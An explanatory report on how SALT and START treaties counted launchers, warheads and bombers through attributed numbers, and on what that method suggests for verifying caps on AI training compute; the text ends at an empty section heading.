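# Counting and attribution rules in strategic arms treaties as models for compute accounting

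## What is a counting rule, and why would a compute cap need one?

A counting rule is a provision in an arms control treaty that fixes how many units an item adds to a limited total. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, put such rules in the long-range nuclear weapons agreements they signed between 1972 and 2010: SALT I, SALT II, START I, START II and New START. Every ceiling in these agreements needed one, because the two sides had to agree on how much of the allowance each missile, submarine or bomber used up. Often they chose a fixed number that had little to do with what the weapon carried on a particular day. More recently, researchers have proposed caps on the computation that developers may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Outsiders can see the places where this computation happens much more easily than the computation itself, just as they can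 see a missile more easily than the warheads inside it.

### Launchers, warheads and satellites

A warhead is the nuclear explosive that a weapon delivers to its target. A ballistic missile is a rocket that sends one or more warheads along a long arc, mostly above the atmosphere. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land and, under the definition in *1979 SALT II* (1979), has a range above 5,500 km. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is launched from a tube in a submarine. A launcher holds and fires the missile, and can be an underground silo, a submarine tube or a large vehicle. A heavy bomber is a long-range aircraft that carries nuclear bombs or cruise missiles.

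Each warhead on a ballistic missile reenters the atmosphere inside a protective shell called a reentry vehicle. Early missiles carried one warhead. Engineers later found ways to put several on the same missile and aim each at its own target, an arrangement called MIRV, for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles.

For most of the Cold War, neither government would let the other's inspectors near these weapons. Each relied on its own monitoring tools, chiefly satellites and radar, which work without anyone entering the other state's territory. The treaties call these tools national technical means. Silos suited this kind of monitoring because they take a long time to build, stay in place, and come with roads and fences. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to argue similarly that silo-based forces leave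 large, fixed infrastructure that outsiders can observe and distinguish from other things. Submarines are harder to follow at sea, but they are built in a small number of shipyards and return to port, where the hatches over their missile tubes are visible on the deck.

A missile's warheads sit at its top under a nose cone, and the missile itself stands in a closed silo or tube. Even with the door open, a missile with three reentry vehicles under its cover looks the same from above as a missile of the same type with one. An analyst using satellite images could therefore count launchers with some confidence but had no direct way to count the warheads on them.

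### The 1972 freeze

The SALT I Interim Agreement, which the two governments signed on 26 May 1972 for a five-year term, had the simplest counting rule of the series. Each launcher counted as one, regardless of which missile it held or how many warheads that missile carried. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, and a protocol set ceilings for submarines and their launch tubes.

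| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers at signature | 1,054 | about 1,618, including some under construction |
| SLBM launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern ballistic missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

A side could raise its SLBM launchers from the starting level to the ceiling only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers. The United States, for example, could add 54 submarine tubes if it gave up 54 older ICBM launchers, keeping its total at 1,710. The articles contain no ICBM figures. They froze ICBM launchers at existing levels, and the Soviet ICBM figure of 1,618 is an American estimate.

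Photographs could verify compliance with most of the remaining provisions. The parties agreed not to enlarge silos significantly, and the two chief negotiators stated on the record that this meant by no more than 10 to 15 percent. They also agreed not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not accept a common definition of "heavy", so the American delegation issued its own. The agreement did not cover mobile ICBM launchers. The United States had wanted to ban them because they were hard to verify, and the Soviet side replied that neither country had any to freeze.

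The parties relied solely on national technical means to verify compliance. Article V barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring or using deliberate concealment against it. Without that promise, a satellite count would have been of little use. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reviews a database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and finds ten non-interference clauses and seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties.

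The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the freeze agreement ignored strategic bombers and did not address warhead numbers, so both sides could still enlarge their forces by fitting MIRVs to the missiles they already had. The American government was counting on this. US briefing notes from the month of signature, available in a privately hosted copy as *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), put the Minuteman force at about 2,100 reentry vehicles with the new Minuteman III missile and 1,100 without it. The same notes concede that Washington had no plans to build more land-based launchers. The freeze on launchers therefore constrained the United States very little and held back the side that was still building them. Russian Life (2007) records that American launcher numbers had not changed since 1967 and that MIRVs gave the country its lead in warheads.

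The Soviet Union also used the same opening. Its statement of forces at the signing of SALT II on 18 June 1979, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1979), listed 1,398 ICBM launchers, 608 of them with MIRVs, and 950 SLBM launchers, 144 of them with MIRVs. The ICBM total was about 220 below the American estimate of 1972, and the SLBM total was exactly at the SALT I ceiling. SALT I counted launchers, and by that count Soviet forces had stayed within bounds, but about a third of the launchers now held missiles with several warheads each.

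### Containers, attributed contents and actual contents

A treaty can count containers, as SALT I did with launchers. It can count actual contents, the warheads physically on each missile, which the literature calls actual loading. Or it can count attributed contents, where the parties agree on a fixed number of warheads for each missile type and multiply it by the number of missiles of that type.

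Suppose a country has 100 missiles of one type, and a treaty counts each as carrying three warheads. Sixty of them do carry three, but the other 40 carry one. Counting containers gives 100, counting attributed contents gives 300, and counting actual contents gives 220 (60 × 3 + 40 × 1).

Confirming the three totals also requires different amounts of access. A satellite is enough for the 100. For the 300, the other side also needs a table of agreed numbers and some way to tell one type of missile from another. For the 220, inspectors have to visit missile bases and look under the nose cones, and both sides need a good deal of trust in the procedure. Attribution is less accurate, but it produces a figure that both sides can work out from a distance. SALT II moved in that direction by treating launchers of a type alike for its MIRV limits, and the later treaties assigned warhead numbers outright.

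An attributed number can be too low. If the parties had assigned one warhead to the type in the example, the total would have been 100 again, with 120 warheads uncounted. Whether the method restrains the parties depends on how the assigned value compares with the number of warheads the missile can carry.

### Training compute

A developer trains an AI model by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its internal parameters step by step. One complete training process is a training run. The work consists almost entirely of simple arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, and its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Developers do the arithmetic on accelerators, chips that perform very many of these operations in parallel. They house thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings with the electricity, cooling and networking to run them together. A common reference chip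 is the Nvidia H100, rated at about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that a threshold can refer to total compute, in FLOP, or to processing speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A cap on training compute usually limits the total for any one run. Ten thousand H100s at full rated speed would perform 10^19 operations a second and reach a total of 10^24 in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. In practice, chips run well below their rated speed, so an estimate for a real run has to allow for that.

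Large data centres are fairly easy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing earlier work, write that satellite surveillance reliably detects data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. Satellites identify them mainly by their cooling equipment. Chips can also be traced, because only a handful of companies make them. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. It located the facilities for only 15 percent of them, though it looked only at large sites.

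Observing a site from outside doesn't reveal how many operations a given training run used. A site just large enough for satellites to detect could pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day of training, or it could spend the whole year answering customers' questions, and the two would look much alike. Daley lists what a monitor might need in order to tell whether a declared run stayed under a threshold: chip inventories, the way the chips are connected, their utilisation, the network traffic and the training workload itself. He doubts that states would readily hand over this information, because it would also reveal how a laboratory organises its most valuable work and which sites serve national security.

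*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the European Union's AI Act, the American executive order of October 2023 and the voluntary British approach all lack an independent technical mechanism for verifying that reported training compute is accurate.

Counting compute resembles the SALT problem, with one difference. A missile has room for only so many warheads. A data centre has a maximum speed, but its total operations grow for as long as its chips run, so anyone who wanted to assign it a fixed number of FLOP would first have to choose a period of time.

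Existing proposals tend to count containers and actual contents. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

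The limit on chips counts containers, while the limits on FLOP apply to their contents. The two fit together reasonably well, since sixteen H100s at full rated speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, though only about a week to reach 10^22. Inside the monitored facilities, however, the draft depends on verifying what the chips do, which at first means giving inspectors ongoing physical access to them.

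A fixed value that both sides could apply without such access, just as arms negotiators assigned a number of warheads to each missile type, would fall between the two. Comparisons between AI and nuclear governance are common, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that look to the nuclear domain for lessons about AI. However, no published proposal appears to apply this treaty method to compute by name. "Attributed compute" is therefore a term coined here for illustration, meaning a fixed compute value that a rule assigns to a facility or a type of model regardless of what anyone ran.

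### Proposals and their standing in December 2026

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them cap training, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range that reflects how little anyone knows about where the danger begins. MIRI gives this uncertainty as its reason for choosing a low limit, 10^24 FLOP, in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Current models already exceed that limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times as much as their limit allows.

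Other recent proposals would restrain AI development without capping FLOP. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes having companies disclose how they divide their computing capacity, having an independent auditor verify the disclosures, and then capping the share used to make models more capable. On 30 November, OpenAI suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Such a limit would apply to the finished model's performance, regardless of how much compute was used to build it.

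No international limit on training compute appears to be in force in December 2026, and the politics are unfavourable. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. The executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable. The two governments did agree that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

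The leaders' later agreement concerns military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports the US Treasury Secretary's account that Trump and Xi Jinping want humans always involved when armed forces use AI. Neither government included this understanding in its written statements after the talks. After the November congressional elections, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* still described an AI treaty with China as something Washington might one day want to push for.

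## How were warheads assigned to missiles?

SALT I counted launchers but not warheads. In the talks that followed, American and Soviet negotiators tried to count warheads too, although neither government was ready to let inspectors look inside a missile. They agreed to assign each missile a number of warheads based on its type. A country will not rely on a new missile until it has test-fired it many times, and other countries can observe those tests by radar and by picking up the missile's radio signals. Negotiators could then apply what observers learned from the tests to every missile of that type.

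### One test settles the type

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979, but the treaty never entered into force. According to the American government's history of the talks, reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay considering the treaty because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Each government then said it would respect the terms as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan followed that policy until May 1986, when he declared that the Soviet Union had not complied and that the United States would stop using the SALT limits as its standard.

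If either side flight-tested a missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, no matter how often the type had also flown with one warhead. The treaty text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), has a similar rule for launchers. Once a launcher had held or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of its type counted as MIRV launchers, except those used only for testing and training.

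A silo containing a missile with one warhead could therefore count toward the MIRV total if the missile belonged to a type that had flown with several warheads, or if the silo belonged to a type that had once held such a missile. The first case was common on the Soviet side. Four Soviet types had flown both with one warhead and with several, according to the list of names in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*: the land-based missiles that Americans called the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, and the submarine-launched SS-N-18.

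*The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a US Congressional Research Service report, gives the American argument for the rule. A closed silo hid a missile's warheads, so the other side had to presume that the missile carried as many as observers had ever seen it carry in flight. Lowenthal calls the rule "once MIRVed, all MIRVed" and notes that the United States had pressed for it long before the Soviet Union accepted it.

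The rule fed four ceilings, each of which formed part of the one above it.

| What each side had to count | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers, heavy bombers and long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft | 2,400, falling to 2,250 from 1 January 1981 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, MIRVed ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, and heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
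| The same without the bombers | 1,200 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 |

A silo for a MIRVed ICBM counted toward all four limits. A side with 820 such silos could add 380 MIRV launchers on submarines and 120 bombers with long-range cruise missiles. This would leave room under the 2,250 limit for 930 single-warhead missiles and other bombers.

The ceilings would have constrained the forces of 1979 unevenly. The Soviet Union had declared 2,348 missile launchers at signature, so it would have had to dismantle some to reach 2,250, even without counting its bombers. But only 752 of them were MIRV launchers, so it could have added 448 more under the ceiling of 1,200.

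### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The launcher rule was hardest to apply to two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, sent to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger during the negotiations, reported that the fields had 180 launchers between them, all of the type that American analysts associated with the SS-19, a MIRVed missile. Intelligence indicated that some of them held SS-19s, while others held the SS-11, an older missile that is not on the treaty's list of MIRVed types.

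Soviet leaders had already told Kissinger that they were willing to treat any missile tested with MIRVs as MIRVed. When the American delegation in Geneva asked about the two fields, Soviet negotiators accepted the American position on launchers as well. Their answers also gave Iklé the first sign that only these fields mixed old missiles with new silos.

The signed treaty names both missile fields and counts all their ICBM launchers in the MIRV totals. The two fields would have used 180 of the 820 MIRVed ICBM launchers allowed to the Soviet Union, or 22 percent, however many of the silos held SS-11s. A silo-by-silo count would have been fairer to Moscow, but American analysts would have had to know which missile was in each silo and notice when a crew replaced an SS-11 with an SS-19. Because the text named the fields, nobody could later claim that some of the silos belonged to a different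 type.

The negotiators also tried to prevent the problem in future launchers. Among launchers built or substantially altered after the treaty took effect, those for MIRVed missiles had to look different on the outside from those for other missiles. A silo being converted counted toward the MIRV total as soon as the work definitely showed that it would hold a MIRVed missile. A converted submarine's tubes counted when the submarine first went back to sea.

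### Tested maxima and the Minuteman III

SALT II did not cap the total number of warheads, but the parties recorded the largest number of reentry vehicles each type of MIRVed missile had carried in flight. The figures ran from four for the SS-17 to fourteen for Poseidon, an American submarine missile. Neither side could test or deploy an existing ICBM type with more than its recorded maximum. Each side could introduce one new type of light ICBM, with at most ten reentry vehicles. No SLBM could have more than fourteen.

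A missile with several warheads carries them on a manoeuvring stage called the bus. The bus turns toward one target, releases a reentry vehicle, then turns toward the next. A country could test a missile with ten release manoeuvres but only six reentry vehicles, and so learn to deliver ten while appearing to deliver six. SALT II prohibited this by limiting the release manoeuvres in a test to the maximum recorded for that missile type, whether or not each manoeuvre released a reentry vehicle.

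Parties could also fit more warheads on a missile by using lighter reentry vehicles. They agreed that existing types with several warheads would not use any reentry vehicle lighter than the lightest already flown on that type. If an existing missile had a single warhead and a bus to aim it, the warhead had to make up at least half of the throw-weight, which is the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the bus and any decoys. Otherwise, a large missile could have carried one light warhead and had a lot of room for more.

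The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three. Washington had this written into SALT II, along with a statement that it had no plans to test or deploy the missile with more than three and would not do so. The recorded maximum remained seven, but this did not affect the treaty's totals, because each Minuteman III silo counted once toward the ceilings whether its missile carried three warheads or seven.

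In May 1982, Reagan proposed a ceiling of 5,000 warheads for each side on no more than 850 missiles, with at most 2,500 of the warheads on ICBMs. Lowenthal calculated the totals that would result if every missile were counted as carrying the maximum number of warheads it had been tested with. The 550 Minuteman IIIs, which carried 1,650 warheads, would count as 3,850 and exceed the ICBM ceiling by themselves. The 320 Poseidon missiles carried between 2,880 and 3,200 warheads and would count as 4,480. He estimated that the Soviet SS-18s, some of which had only one warhead, carried 2,108 and would count as 4,312. This last figure assumes fourteen warheads on each missile, because the Soviet Union had reportedly tested the SS-18 in a way that would allow it to dispense fourteen, although SALT II recorded ten.

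Lowenthal concluded from his table that both countries would have to cut their missile forces drastically to fit under the ceiling. He also concluded that they would have a reason to load every missile to its tested maximum, since the treaty would count it as fully loaded anyway. But he doubted that either side would accept a mere assurance like the one about Minuteman III when the forces were smaller and a few hundred hidden warheads mattered more.

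### Agreed numbers in START I

START I was the first treaty in the series to limit warheads directly. The parties signed it on 31 July 1991 and it entered into force on 5 December 1994, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1997). Each side had seven years to reduce to 6,000 attributed warheads, with no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles. Article III, as printed in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START I Treaty*, contains the counting rules.

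For each existing missile type, the parties recorded a warhead count per missile in a data memorandum attached to the treaty. Every deployed launcher counted as containing a missile, even while the missile was out for maintenance, so neither side could lower its total by temporarily emptying silos.

The American government's commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, explains that the parties treated the initial warhead numbers and throw-weights for existing missile types as agreed. Listing other data in the memorandum did not generally mean that the other side accepted them, so either side could still challenge them. The parties updated the memorandum every six months, and within five days of certain changes. They could enter new warhead numbers for most missile types under the rules for removing warheads, described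 later, but the values for the SS-18 could not change.

The Federation of American Scientists (1991) compiled the numbers of missiles and warheads that the two sides declared as of 1 September 1990. For each missile type, dividing warheads by missiles gives the number of warheads attributed to each missile, which can be compared with the maximum tested number that SALT II recorded eleven years earlier.

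| Missile type | Owner | Tested maximum in SALT II | Deployed missiles, 1990 | Attributed number in START I | Attributed warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | 7 | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Poseidon | United States | 14 | 192 | 10 | 1,920 |
| Trident I | United States | 7 | 384 | 8 | 3,072 |
| SS-17 | Soviet Union | 4 | 47 | 4 | 188 |
| SS-18 | Soviet Union | 10 | 308 | 10 | 3,080 |
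| SS-19 | Soviet Union | 6 | 300 | 6 | 1,800 |
| SS-N-18 | Soviet Union | 7 | 224 | 3, lowered from 7 | 672 |

The negotiators kept the tested maximum for the three Soviet land-based types, but went well below it for Minuteman III and Poseidon, to about the number of warheads the United States deployed on them. Counting these two types at their 1979 maxima would have added 2,768 warheads to the 8,210 attributed to American missiles. The number for Trident I rose by one, an increase SALT II had permitted for a submarine missile. The attributed number in START I was therefore negotiated, and for some types test evidence was only a starting point.

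The parties could accept lower attributed numbers partly because Article V of START I prohibited testing or deploying a missile with more reentry vehicles than its attributed number. It also prohibited raising the number for any type. The attributed number was therefore a maximum for each missile as well as a multiplier for calculating the total. START I also let each side inspect a sample of the other's missiles to check that they stayed within this maximum, which SALT II had not done.

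The general rule counted each reentry vehicle as one warhead, but an agreed statement among the treaty documents hosted by the Federation of American Scientists exempts an old missile, the SS-11. The statement also exempts it from the ban on deploying more reentry vehicles than the attributed number. The two sides counted 326 SS-11s as 326 warheads, though some presumably carried more than one reentry vehicle, since the exemption would otherwise have had no purpose.

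### New types and the 40 percent floor

The memorandum could not list missiles that did not exist yet, so a new type was assigned the largest number of reentry vehicles with which either side had flown it. The parties also counted release manoeuvres, as they had under SALT II. If a missile released five reentry vehicles in a test and its bus then made three more release manoeuvres without releasing anything, the flight counted as a test of eight reentry vehicles. Manoeuvres for releasing decoys did not count if they differed from those for releasing warheads.

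A tested maximum by itself would have left a gap. A country could build a large missile, test it with only three small warheads, have it counted as three, and later add as many as the missile could lift. START I therefore set a floor based on the missile's size:

attributed number ≥ the nearest whole number below (0.40 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle flown on the type)

A hypothetical missile has a throw-weight of 3,000 kg. Its owner has tested it with four reentry vehicles, the lightest of which weighs 170 kg.

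1. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 1,200 kg.
2. Dividing 1,200 by 170 gives 7.06.
3. The nearest whole number below 7.06 is 7, so the missile counts as at least seven.

The missile was tested with four warheads, but the minimum is seven, so it counts as seven. A hundred of these missiles add 700 warheads to the total instead of 400. If the lightest reentry vehicle had weighed 350 kg, the division would have given 3.43, the minimum would have been three, and the missile would have counted as four.

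The floor also applied to new missiles with a single reentry vehicle. The invented missile could count as one warhead only if the result of the division was no greater than two, so its warhead had to weigh at least 600 kg, or a fifth of the throw-weight. The owner could still build a big missile with one warhead, but the warhead had to be heavy enough to use up a good part of the missile's capacity. Forty percent is a lenient standard, because a missile that devoted 60 percent of its throw-weight to reentry vehicles could carry more of them than its floor. However, its owner would have to avoid testing that load, and Article V prohibited deploying it.

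The 40 percent rule covered new missiles whose front section, the part holding the warheads, followed an existing design. If a side developed a fundamentally new front section, a joint commission had to decide whether the rule applied. Until it decided, the treaty attributed to the missile the maximum number of warheads it had been tested with. To keep the sides from easily avoiding the rule's minimum this way, the treaty allowed each side no more than two such missile types.

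### Why the test signals had to stay readable

Both halves of the rule for new types depended on what the other side could learn from test flights. During a test, a missile continually radios telemetry to its engineers, which includes measurements such as engine performance and acceleration. Lowenthal explains that observers can follow the release of warheads by radar and other surveillance even when a Soviet test stays over Soviet territory. Throw-weight is harder to determine because an analyst has to calculate it from the missile's performance between launch and reentry, which depends largely on intercepting and understanding the telemetry. Without a throw-weight figure, nobody could calculate the 40 percent floor independently.

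SALT II let each side send its telemetry in any form, including encrypted, so long as it did not deliberately withhold information in a way that impeded verification. It left open who would judge whether encryption broke this rule. Lowenthal reports that the Soviet Union was often accused of encrypting test telemetry to hinder verification, but that American officials denied it had succeeded. The only remedy was to take complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint forum for negotiating them, which could not issue rulings.

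START I replaced the test of intent with a duty to share telemetry. Article X, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty text, required a side testing an ICBM or SLBM to broadcast all the telemetry from measurements made on board. The testing side could not encrypt or jam the signals, send them in a narrow beam that only its own receivers could catch, or store them in a capsule for later recovery. After the flight, it had to hand over tapes of the broadcast and data to help the other side interpret them. Each side still chose which measurements to make.

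Each side could withhold measurements from eleven flight tests a year by encrypting them or storing them in a capsule. At most four of these tests could be of any one missile type that had flown with a bus, and a test using both methods counted as two. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, had told the Senate in 1979 that a weapon needed between 20 and 30 tests before anyone could consider it reliable. A country that spread 25 tests of a MIRVed missile over three years could hide at most twelve, leaving at least thirteen readable. Those would probably give the other side enough data to estimate the throw-weight, although the owner could choose which flights to hide.

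### A sample force

The rule's effect on a total is easiest to see with a small force. The attributed numbers below come from the START I memorandum. The loadings are invented, but all would have been legal because none exceeds its attributed number. Trident I appears as one submarine with 24 tubes, and Peacekeeper is a large American ICBM with ten warheads.

| Type | Missiles | Attributed number | Attributed warheads | Invented actual loading | Actual warheads |
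|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 50 | 3 | 150 | 30 carry three, 20 carry one | 110 |
| Trident I | 24 | 8 | 192 | all carry six | 144 |
| Peacekeeper | 10 | 10 | 100 | all carry ten | 100 |
| Total | 84 | | 442 | | 354 |

The attributed total of 442 warheads exceeds the actual total of 354 by 88, or about a quarter. The owner could secretly add those 88 warheads without breaking the treaty or changing its count. Cutting the actual total to 200 would not create any more room under the ceiling. To lower the count, the owner would have to retire missiles or go through the treaty's formal procedure for reducing the number attributed to a missile type.

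### What the rule gained and what it cost

Assigning a warhead number to each missile type greatly reduced what each side had to observe. In September 1990 the two countries declared 4,010 deployed ballistic missiles of nineteen types, with 17,626 attributed warheads. Anyone could calculate the warhead total from the number assigned to each type and a count of its missiles, which came from satellites and the exchanged data. Most of the evidence for the assigned numbers came from a few hundred test launches over decades, at 20 to 30 per type.

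Attributing warheads by missile type depended on being able to tell one type from another. SALT II treated an ICBM as new if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of propellant from existing missiles, or if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed from theirs by more than 5 percent. According to the history that the Aerospace Corporation reproduces, the Soviet SS-16 ICBM appeared to share components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile outside the treaty, and telling their deployments apart would have been very difficult. The United States therefore sought and obtained a complete ban on the SS-16.

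The attribution rules mainly penalized lightly loaded missiles, which counted as carrying more warheads than they did. The most extreme case was Ukraine, which inherited part of the Soviet force when the Soviet Union broke up. By 2001 Ukraine had sent every nuclear warhead on its territory to Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*. The treaty data still listed it as holding accountable weapons because it had not finished dismantling the missiles and bombers that had carried the warheads, and these counted at their full attributed numbers even though they were empty.

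Overcounting was harder to correct for submarines. Lowenthal pointed out that a government can add or remove land-based missiles one at a time, but submarine missiles only a whole submarine's worth at a time. An Ohio-class submarine with 24 Trident I missiles at eight warheads each counted as 192 warheads, so 26 of them would have filled nearly all of Reagan's proposed limit of 5,000. A navy that preferred many submarines with few warheads on each, to spread its force across more of the ocean, would have had the same number counted per submarine as one that loaded every missile fully.

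Whether this is a fault depends on what the ceiling is for. The attributed total can be badly wrong as a record of how many warheads are on missiles today, as the Ukrainian case shows. But it is the better guide if the ceiling is meant to limit how many warheads a country could launch after a few weeks of loading, because an empty place on a missile then matters almost as much as a full one. In 1982 Lowenthal was concerned about breakout, a rapid move past the limit. He argued that without a rule that counted each missile at its tested maximum, a country could quite easily add warheads to missiles that the treaty had counted as lightly loaded.

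START I weakened that protection by counting each Minuteman III as carrying three warheads, although the missile had been tested with seven. This lowered the count for the 500 American missiles by 2,000 warheads. To guard against those warheads being loaded, the Soviet Union had to rely on the ban on loading more than three per missile and on its inspectors' right to look under the nose cones.

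## Why did bombers count for fewer weapons than they could carry?

The counting method used for missiles did not suit bombers. A missile stands for years with its warheads mounted, and its test flights show roughly how many it can carry. A bomber can carry various mixes of bombs, short-range missiles and cruise missiles, and it now normally carries none because both countries keep the weapons in storage. Four treaties each used a different rule. An American B-52H, equipped for 20 nuclear weapons, would have counted as ten warheads under START I, 20 under START II and one under New START. SALT II had no warhead total, so it counted the aircraft as a single vehicle and limited its cruise missiles separately.

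### SALT II and the average of 28

An air-launched cruise missile (ALCM) is a small pilotless jet that a bomber releases far from the target. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) describes the American designs of the 1970s as flying below 200 feet at about 530 miles an hour, with a radar reflection roughly a thousandth of a B-52's. One B-52 with 20 ALCMs could attack 20 targets, so Soviet negotiators wanted to count such bombers under the same limit as MIRVed missiles. The United States asked to keep 250 of them outside that limit, and the two sides settled on 120 in 1977. That is why SALT II allowed 1,200 MIRVed missiles but 1,320 MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers combined.

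The United States also wanted the freedom to put cruise missiles on wide-bodied transport aircraft. Huisken reports that the Soviets replied that if a B-52 with 20 missiles counted as one MIRVed system, an aircraft with 60 should count as three.

SALT II counted each bomber once and limited the missiles instead. Under the Federation of American Scientists' text of the treaty, each side could deploy an average of at most 28 long-range cruise missiles per bomber equipped to carry them. For this average, each bomber counted as carrying the most missiles that any bomber of its type was equipped for, even if it carried none. A further statement barred both sides from equipping their existing bomber types for more than 20 missiles each.

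No existing type could have more than 20 missiles, so an average of 28 mattered only for larger aircraft that neither side had yet built. Five bombers could have 140 missiles between them, so a side could have had one 60-missile aircraft for every four B-52s with 20 each. Each aircraft would still have used only one place under the ceiling of 1,320.

SALT II's rule for aircraft carrying ballistic missiles was stricter. It counted each long-range ballistic missile that a bomber was equipped to carry as a separate vehicle, so a bomber equipped for four would have counted as four vehicles toward the treaty's limit.

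### Half the load, the full load, then one

START I limited warheads, so the negotiators had to decide how many warheads each bomber would count as. According to the Federation of American Scientists' text of the treaty, each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, for up to 150 aircraft, and each Soviet one counted as eight, for up to 180. The treaty allowed the United States to equip a bomber for as many as 20 of these missiles, and the Soviet Union for as many as 16.

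| | Bombers at the discounted rate | Attributed to each | Allowed on each | Attributed total | Allowed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 150 | 10 | 20 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Soviet Union | 180 | 8 | 16 | 1,440 | 2,880 |

Each side could leave half of its allowed air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs) out of the count. This applied only to the first 150 American or 180 Soviet bombers. Each additional bomber counted as the number of ALCMs for which its type and variant was equipped. A 151st American bomber equipped for 20 would have added 20 warheads to the total, twice as many as the 150th.

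A bomber without long-range ALCMs counted as one warhead, no matter how many bombs or short-range missiles it could carry. Several provisions kept the parties from abusing this rule. If one bomber of a type was equipped for long-range ALCMs, every bomber of that type counted as equipped for them unless it was visibly different. Neither side could keep long-range nuclear ALCMs at the bases of bombers that counted as one warhead. The treaty also banned cruise missiles with two or more warheads, which would have doubled a bomber's load without changing its count.

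START II, which the presidents signed in January 1993, dropped the discount. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* attributes to each bomber the number of nuclear weapons for which its type or variant is "actually equipped", including bombs and short-range missiles. A memorandum lists the values: 20 for the B-52H, 16 for the B-1B and the B-2, and 12 for the Russian Blackjack. The Russian Bear H came in two variants, one with 16 weapons and one with six, so START I's count of eight per bomber had been too low for the first and too high for the second.

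These were still attributed numbers, since an empty B-52H counted as 20 weapons. They were much closer to capacity, though, and START II let each side check them. Each side had to exhibit one bomber of every type and variant, and up to ten inspectors could spend up to two hours examining its weapons bay and the places on its exterior where it could carry weapons. Inspectors could make the same checks on bombers at air bases during routine inspections. A side that wanted to change a number had to give 90 days' notice and then exhibit the altered aircraft. START II never entered into force, so these rules were never used.

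New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, went to the other extreme. It counted the warheads actually on missiles but only one warhead for each deployed heavy bomber equipped for nuclear arms. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *New START*.

The effect is easiest to see with one force. In 2000 the United States had 94 B-52Hs and 21 B-2s, and the B-2 did not carry long-range ALCMs. If all 115 aircraft counted as deployed nuclear bombers, the three warhead treaties would give these totals:

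| Treaty | Each B-52H | Each B-2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 10 | 1 | 961 |
| START II | 20 | 16 | 2,216 |
| New START | 1 | 1 | 115 |

### Slow aircraft and empty aircraft

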